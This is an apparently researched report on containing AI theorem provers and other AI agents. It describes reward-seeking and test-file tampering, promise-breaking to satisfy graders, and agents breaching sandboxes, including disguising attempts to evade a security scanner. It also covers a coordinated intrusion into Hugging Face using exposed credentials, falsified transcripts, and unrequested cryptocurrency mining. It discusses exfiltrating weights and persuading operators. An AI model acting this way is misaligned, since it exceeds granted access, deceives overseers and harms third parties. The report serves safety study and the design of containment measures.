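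They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other authority. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The later checkpoints had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to everything they read.

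Another test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

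The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved its character. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one point of style, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for Redwood's version. The same kind of training raised the difference less in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

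The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. None of the tests involved formal proofs, and safety training might have changed the results. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the implanted beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

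There is no obvious reason why a model would learn to seek a passing result from a programming grader but not from a proof checker. The proof checker is a much better grader because it accepts very little that isn't a proof, so a reward-seeking prover has few ways to cheat within the file, but it could still cheat outside it. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of cases.

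### Aims that have nothing to do with the proof

A prover could also have picked up an aim in training that concerns neither proofs nor rewards. Training selects for results, and different aims can lead to the same results. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A general-purpose model is trained extensively on other tasks before anyone asks it to prove a theorem, and it could still have aims from that training while it searches.

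Such a prover might be an excellent mathematician, since finding proofs would keep it in use, earn its operators' trust and perhaps get it better tools. Højmark and colleagues call a model an instrumental reward-seeker if it seeks the grader's approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A terminal reward-seeker values the approval for its own sake. Their measurements don't distinguish the two, so they can't show how common unrelated aims are.

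Aims unrelated to the proof would be the hardest to guard against. Operators can give Minsky's machine less reason to act on the world by giving it easier problems or more processors, and they can do the same for a reward-seeker by securing the checker. A prover with an unrelated aim might want a network connection whatever theorem it was working on, and more resources would only help it pursue that aim.

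### Provers that know only mathematics

The simplest remedy would be a prover that has never learned of anything it could harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a library-building agent that comes close. Its only tool would be a theorem prover, it would train only on mathematics and computer science, and it would never learn to communicate with people about other subjects. They argue that having no significant knowledge of the world beyond these fields restricts the agent's potential to seek power. Such an agent would lack both the awareness of the world and the ability to act on it that Minsky's machine needs.

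Safety here depends mostly on the restriction on tools, because an agent could still learn about the outside world despite the restriction on knowledge. Computer science includes networks, operating systems, cryptography and methods for breaking into computers. An agent that had read all of it would know a lot about the kind of machine it was running on. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) also note in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer the existence of an outside world without observing it directly.

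Limiting what an AI system knows is hardest for the work that guaranteed-safe AI needs most. Operators could leave the riskier parts of computer science out of a prover's knowledge if they only wanted theorems about prime numbers, but not if the prover has to verify operating systems. An AI system that builds world models for guaranteed-safe AI also has to know about the world.

The plan for training the agent also involves systems with more knowledge than the agent has. One AI system first indexes the existing literature, and language models then translate its statements into formal ones. Dalrymple and colleagues assign the indexing to a system at ASL-3, the level on Anthropic's scale for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. Even if the finished prover needed little containment, the systems used to train it might need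 more.

A well-informed model could still be harmless if it had the right aim. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a language model that only predicts. Given part of a text, it works out what the world must be like for that text to exist, then predicts what comes next. They assume the model is myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as good as possible and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. They imagine that such a model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions. One could get a proof from it by asking what a careful mathematician would write next.

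Hubinger and colleagues allow one exception, which is that the model may be predicting an agent that would turn the world into a supercomputer. This matters for proofs that no mathematician has been able to find, because the most likely author of such a proof may be a very powerful AI. They also list other things a language model might be, including a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They were unsure whether describing a model as a predictor still fits after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The o3 results add to this doubt, because the model's behaviour depended more and more on the grader as reinforcement learning went on.

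The best-known prover of 2026 had broad knowledge and was not a pure predictor. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and Yao's experiments used GPT-5.4. Both belong to families of general-purpose models. Operators could choose a specialised prover with less knowledge, but they have a strong reason not to as long as general models find proofs that specialised ones miss.

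### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

If a prover has to be capable and well informed, its designers can still try to arrange matters so that power over the outside world would be useless to it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent with this property, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It works in episodes:

1. An operator starts an episode in a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks. The computer has a formally verified operating system and no connection to the outside.
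2. BoMAI prints a text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this up to a fixed number of times.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The operator leaves, and what happened in the room can now affect the world. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

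BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards, so any power it gained outside would come too late to increase them. Cohen and colleagues note that an automated reward-giver could replace the operator for simple tasks. A proof checker would suit this role well, giving a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

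BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It considers a huge set of world models (programs that predict its observations and rewards) and acts on the one that is most probable given its experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true world model and the mentor's actual way of choosing actions are among the candidates BoMAI considers. Under these assumptions, they prove that the chance of a mentor episode shrinks towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

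A wrong world model can fit BoMAI's experience perfectly. The reward might be the number that the operator types, or the number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two have always been equal. But if BoMAI believed that the number in memory was what counted, it would have a reason to influence the outside world. It might trick the operator into starting some process there that would later change that number.

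Cohen and colleagues respond with a penalty on memory. A candidate model may use only a fixed number of memory cells, n, to predict what happens during an episode, though it may use any number between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode, because it then has to track only the room. A model in which BoMAI's actions change outside events, which in turn change its reward, has to track more.

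The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model. If it does, the chance that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models and stays with them approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that, among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. This finding falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for every accurate model of the real world.

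"Eventually" is a serious weakness, since a dangerous agent could do its damage in an early episode. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the early episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn very quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. BoMAI also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope designers of practical systems can borrow its features.

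The operator in the room is another difficulty. BoMAI could present a convincing but wrong solution. Cohen and colleagues consider this a nuisance rather than a danger, and a proof checker would largely prevent it. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can carry out a threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. This seems right for threats the operator recognizes, but an agent that doesn't care about the outside world also has no reason to avoid harming it by accident.

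BoMAI's lack of ambition depends on its confinement to the room. If the computer had a network connection, BoMAI could take over outside processors early in an episode and use them to earn more reward before the episode ended. It would then have the same reason as Minsky's machine to seize them. The design uses containment during the episode to remove the motive for seeking power afterward, so operators would still have to build the container.

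### An oracle that gains only from unread answers

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes a different incentive, the incentive to manipulate people through its answers. Here, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle wants to escape and that its answers are its only means of doing so. The danger is that it will choose an answer that manipulates people into releasing it.

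In their design, the oracle answers, and then a random process decides who will see the answer. Usually people do, but the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer and an automatic system waits to find out how accurate it was. The reward is then:

> reward = I × S(F, o)

The oracle's reward is I × S, where I is 1 if its answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S scores the oracle's answer, o, against F, the true value of the quantity in question, and is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. One such score is −(F − o)². Because the oracle can be rewarded only if nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing from a manipulative answer. It does best by accurately predicting what F would be if the answer stayed secret.

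Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. For example, a company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, in which nobody saw the forecast, and its error on these fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained inaccurate because they predicted what the companies would earn if nobody saw the forecasts.

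Theorems don't have this drawback, because a valid proof stays valid when people read it. A proof checker is also the kind of automatic judge that the design needs, provided the prover can't manipulate it. A prover that pursued only this reward would gain nothing by hiding a message in its choice of proof, which Christiano's genie might do. However, the operators would sometimes have to throw away a proof that took weeks to find. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that could avoid this waste, in which erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning.

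*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of two parallel worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence the actual world. This reasoning covers influence through the answer but not what a prover might do while it is still searching, because the search comes before the two worlds divide.

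For example, suppose a valid proof earns a reward of 1, but only if there is an erasure, which happens 1 percent of the time. The prover has a 50 percent chance of finding a proof on its own computer and an 80 percent chance if it takes over some servers. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 without the servers and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 with them. Both numbers are small because erasures are rare, but taking over the servers still raises the expected reward by 60 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming a perfect box, which the operators would again have to provide.

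Both designs also start from an agent whose objective somebody has written down, whereas AI companies train language models with rewards and find out afterwards how they behave. In one respect, the o3 results are encouraging for these designs, which need an agent that cares about its reward. If a prover valued only the current episode's reward, for its own sake, BoMAI's sealed room might well make it indifferent to the rest of the world. A prover that sought rewards only to gain influence later would care about what happened after the door opened, but it would behave just like the first prover while somebody was grading it.

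## Network access, computing resources and copied weights

A prover can pursue its aims only through what it can reach during its run. This includes the computer that runs its tools, the networks around that computer, other people's servers, and the files that contain the prover itself. Since late 2025, AI developers have published several accounts of models interfering with such resources without being asked. None of the incidents described here happened during a proof search, but one of the models involved had settled a famous mathematical problem.

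### What a run can do to other computers

A prover built on a large language model usually runs on at least two computers. One holds its weights, which RAND, an American research institute, defines as all the parameters a model learns in training. Another contains the sandbox, where Lean and the prover's other programs run. The prover sends commands to the sandbox and receives the results as text.

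Unauthorized access means that the prover uses a tool or a network connection beyond what its operators granted. A proof search gives it many reasons to do so. The prover may need a theorem that is probably in a paper online, or a library that the sandbox lacks. Somebody else may already have proved the result and stored the proof privately, and the checker would accept a stolen proof because it is still valid. Telling the prover not to use a connection helps only if the prover obeys, so the limits that matter are which connections exist and which commands the computers at the other end will carry out.

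Resource acquisition means obtaining computing power, money or credentials that the operators did not provide. Credentials are passwords and digital keys that identify users to a computer. A prover whose search runs short of processors would benefit from more. It could rent them with money, or use stolen credentials to get into accounts that already have some. Operators can cap the computing power they supply and keep payment details and credentials out of the sandbox. These measures don't protect other people's servers, so operators also have to limit which servers the prover can reach.

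Self-exfiltration means the prover copies its own weights to computers its operators do not control. A proof search gives the prover less reason to do this, since a copy is useless until it has suitable processors to run on. But a copy could continue the search after the operators ran out of money or gave up. Operators can store the weights where no program in the sandbox can read them and cap the total data that leaves their servers.

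None of these effects need leave any trace in the file that the checker receives.

When a model acts outside its sandbox, its weights usually stay on its operators' servers, though headlines tend to call this an escape. The model sends every command to outside computers from those servers, so switching them off stops the commands but doesn't undo any damage. A prover that had copied its weights out and found processors to run them could continue even after its operators had switched off all their own computers.

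### The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

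On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI was testing the model, which was new and general-purpose, on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

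The result has held up to unusually thorough checking. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter version, which all nine of them had verified. They note that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In June, *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on turning research mathematics into formal proofs, reported a Lean version of 14,831 lines that takes two earlier published results as given.

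This kind of search may not need a network. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that found the central idea of the disproof without internet access. The system worked in 15 rounds and carried partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. Its operators already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have helped.

Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had misbehaved on other tasks inside the company. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes tried to act outside the sandbox.

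In one incident, an OpenAI model found a real improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit code publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted the code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7.

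In the other incident, OpenAI had given the model a problem, and the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the computers that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that the purpose was to get past the scanner.

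OpenAI reports nothing of this sort from the search that disproved Erdős's conjecture, but it has published only an abridged record of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained their instructions less well as runs got longer, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve.

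OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, the company had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no numbers. It also drew the tasks from incidents it already knew about, so the test is a poor check for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not have attempted the same thing in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because the tasks were imperfectly reconstructed. In that case, there may have been less to catch.

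The cases rated "low severity" also include some odd behaviour. In one of the missed cases, the model explored its user's other computers and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. In another, the model issued a command to shut down every program on its machine that it had permission to shut down, but the command timed out before it took effect.

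### The Hugging Face intrusion

A day after that post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much larger incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can attack software. In each task, the model must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. It had also left off the new safeguards it had just described. The models had no direct internet access, and the agents, each a separate run of a model on its own task, were supposed to be isolated from one another.

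METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that some agents began leaving messages for one another on July 8. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents eventually used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

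Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of them tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They thought Hugging Face might hold useful clues. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents joined the attack that followed.

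According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands without authorization on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services, storing data in one and relaying traffic through another.

It was also pointless. Like a proof checker, OpenAI's scorer assessed only what the agents submitted, not how they had obtained it, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out at the start.

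The message board also weakened the limit set by each agent's computing budget. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the board let agents pool work and computing power from separate runs. For example, the agent that started the main board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Giving each of a thousand provers a modest budget keeps any single project within that budget only if the provers can't combine their efforts.

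The intrusion also shows the difference between acting outside a sandbox and copying weights. The agents were acting on another company's servers, but they still depended on OpenAI's. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know the cause but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

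On July 19, agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. From there, they reached part of the company's research infrastructure.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. One team noticed message-board activity in late May, and a security alert in late June led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more tightly. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

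METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the runs and found at least 96 in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. These were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts. Operators who want to audit a prover's run would need a record that the prover can't alter.

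### Unrequested mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud, a computing service, flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train ROME, an AI agent for programming and other multi-step work. ROME's developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, and when the developers compared the times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

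ROME opened a connection to an outside address that could have given somebody remote access to the server. It also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The first warning came from the firewall, not from the developers' measurements of training progress.

The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further goal, but they don't identify one. They also don't report how much currency the agent mined or who would have received it. The model could have picked up the idea from its training data, which may well describe people mining with spare processors. The case shows that an agent can divert computing power its operators need, but gives little indication of why.

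### Persistence, conflicting instructions or hidden aims

Commentators disagreed about how dramatically to describe the behaviour of OpenAI's mathematical model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the writer Ed Zitron mocked "escaping sandbox" as a grand way to say that the model had ignored instructions. The policy analyst Nathan Calvin, by contrast, found OpenAI's tone too calm for a case in which a model had posted confidential code in public.

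Zitron has a point about the speedrun, because the model had two incompatible instructions about where to post its results and followed the wrong one. That conflict explains why the code went to GitHub, but not why the model spent an hour breaking through a barrier to put it there. Earlier models also tried to submit publicly but gave up when they couldn't find a way out, so the difference was the new model's persistence.

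Persistence also explains much of the Hugging Face intrusion. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

This should worry anyone who runs a prover, because many tasks in mathematics may be impossible. Since a conjecture may be false, operators can ask for either a proof or a disproof, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and many others are too hard. OpenAI plans to reward its models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. With an open conjecture, though, nobody knows whether stopping is right. People had failed to settle Erdős's question for nearly 80 years, and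 a prover that gave up easily would probably have failed too.

The agents did some things that persistence at a task doesn't explain. OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success. Over 90 percent of the agents on the board before the attack joined in, often after recognizing that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. A few refused, and some of these called the attack unethical. The agents seem to have adopted goals from one another, and the group's pursuit of general-purpose access looks a lot like instrumental convergence.

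A hidden aim is harder to establish. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In the cases METR saw, agents that explained why they wanted to falsify their transcripts always said it was to fool the automated scorer, never people. However, METR had to leave much of the transcript reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. An aim that a model never wrote down might not show up in transcripts. ROME's mining fits the other two explanations least well, since it wasn't a way to finish a task and nobody's instructions called for it.

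Other cases may provide more evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

The right change to training depends on why the model misbehaves. A model that is too persistent needs to learn when to stop, and one that confuses its instructions needs to learn whose instructions take priority. Neither lesson would remove a hidden aim. A container has to hold the model whatever the cause.

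In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. But the remaining risk in each run would add up over many searches.

### How long it would take to copy the weights

There appears to be no documented case of self-exfiltration by a prover. The accounts of the 2026 incidents describe stolen credentials, code and data, but no model that copied out its own weights. OpenAI moved the weights of its research model into restricted storage after the Hugging Face intrusion, but this was the company securing its own files. METR's report is weak evidence on this point because the extent of the security breach was outside its scope.

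Copying weights is harder than most other kinds of theft because the files are so large. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes that operators limit the total data that can leave their servers, so that even an attacker who completely controls those servers can't send the weights out quickly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

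Suppose a prover's weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and its operators let only one megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, leave each day. Sending the weights would take 10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ days, which is about 2,700 years. The result depends heavily on the limit:

| Data allowed out each day | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | about 2,700 years |
| 1 gigabyte | about 2.7 years |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days |
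| 1 terabyte | 1 day |

The last row is roughly the position of a company with a popular chatbot. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a blog post, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. A commenter thought both figures could be as high as 10 terabytes, counting the text from a single data centre. The company's limit must be high enough to let it serve its customers, so a limit alone would delay a thief by only about a day. Still, Roy Rinberg, who has studied ways to tighten such limits, writes that Anthropic has adopted such limits.

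A prover has far less to send. If a line of Lean averages 50 bytes, the 14,831-line version of the unit distance proof takes up about three-quarters of a megabyte, so at a megabyte a day it could be sent within a day. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would come to about 850 megabytes and take more than two years to send at that rate. Compression would shorten the wait, but the operators would probably prefer to raise the limit for a proof of that size. They could also allow each run to send a single file of up to a gigabyte and nothing else. Even if the prover filled that file with pieces of its weights, it would get out only a thousandth of them.

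The figure of 2,700 years depends on several assumptions, some of which could easily fail. It assumes that the limit covers every way data could leave, including backups, covert channels and disks that somebody carries away. It also assumes that the limit applies to all runs combined. A thousand provers, each allowed a megabyte a day, could send different pieces of the same weights and finish in 2.7 years. They would have to coordinate, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did so without permission.

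The prover might also have less than a terabyte to send. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression makes stolen weights easier to move. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would cut the time to about 270 years. If the prover were a modified version of a model that anyone can download, it might need to send only the modifications.

Finally, the upload limit has to stay in force. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. A prover with that kind of access to the device that enforces the limit could raise the limit. Greenblatt points out that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce, which should make such a device easier to protect than a whole network. The device would have to be impossible to reconfigure from any computer the prover can reach.

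Such a limit does very little against the other effects. One megabyte can hold 10,000 commands of 100 characters each. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that set off the attack would fit in a few kilobytes, and so would a persuasive message to one of the operators.

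## Influence on operators and the building of world models

Influence on operators means any effect that a run has through people. An operator persuaded by a prover's message can do things for it that the prover can't, such as open a network connection or pay for more processors. Most of this influence looks like ordinary work, such as progress reports, requests for more time or access, suggested definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems that help to prove a larger one), and recommendations about what to prove next.

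A suggested lemma is fairly harmless because the kernel checks its proof. A suggested definition is riskier because the kernel doesn't check whether it means what the operators think. Advice on what to prove next can also mislead the operators, for example by steering them towards a specification that doesn't cover a program's most serious flaw.

The kernel can't verify a prover's reports of how close it is to a proof. Suppose a prover has worked for three weeks and reports that only one lemma is missing, and that it could prove this lemma within days if it had internet access. The operators can confirm that the lemma would complete the proof, but not that the prover could prove it that quickly. The lemma may be as hard to prove as the original theorem.

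AI systems' reports on their own work are often wrong even when there is no sign that the errors were planned. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, cites a benchmark called MLR-Bench, whose creators found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 percent of the cases they inspected. It also cites an evaluation that found 114 integrity failures, mostly claims of work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

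### Explanations that come with a proof

A progress report reaches its reader without passing any check, but an attempt at persuasion in the finished proof would have to pass through the filter. If Christiano's genie hid a threat in a proof, the owner could block it by letting the filter report only yes or no.

An exposition, meaning an account of a proof that helps people understand it, is harder to classify. Mathematicians badly want expositions because they usually care about why a theorem is true, and nobody can learn that by reading 17 million lines of Lean. An exposition describes the finished proof and may arrive in the same file, as comments. But Lean discards comments before the proof reaches the kernel, so a manipulative exposition doesn't affect whether the proof passes. The comments are technically part of the output, but they are as unchecked as an email sent to the operators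 during the run.

Because the proof has been checked, readers can still rely on the theorem even if a bad exposition misleads them about why it holds. The danger lies in claims that go beyond the theorem, such as that the same method would settle a more important question if the prover had more computing power. The operators could delete the comments and have a different AI system, one that had no contact with the run, write an exposition from the proof alone, though the prover would still have chosen the argument that the new exposition describes.

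### How far AI can sway experts

There seem to be no published experiments on people who run AI provers. The closest evidence comes from experts in other fields, mostly medicine.

In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with sound advice scored 84.9 percent. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. The effect on the three affected cases was probably larger, since the advice on the other three had no planted errors.

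Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Operators would come to trust a prover in much the same way if its lemmas had been correct for weeks.

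Ordinary use may be less worrying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. But nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's work, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of deliberately bad advice.

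Scientific reviewers also act on AI comments fairly often. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR, a large AI conference, in which an AI system commented on a random half of the reviews. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), reviewers revised their reviews 26.6 percent of the time, and acceptance rates didn't change. The system was meant to improve the reviews, so it's unclear what effect it could have had if it had been trying to get papers accepted.

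*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which persuasion was the only aim. An earlier review of seven studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), had found that language models could match human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

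The people being persuaded were survey participants, not experts. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). The advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims the AI systems made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

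When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a good deal for elections but much less for a prover's operators, because they need only a minute to grant network access.

Knowing that an adviser has an interest in their choice may not protect people. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice.

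Requests for access raise a slightly different problem, since the operator only has to say yes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40 percent of the time. People approved helpful-looking requests most often. Across the study, about nine in ten of those who had to decide let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while about a third let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

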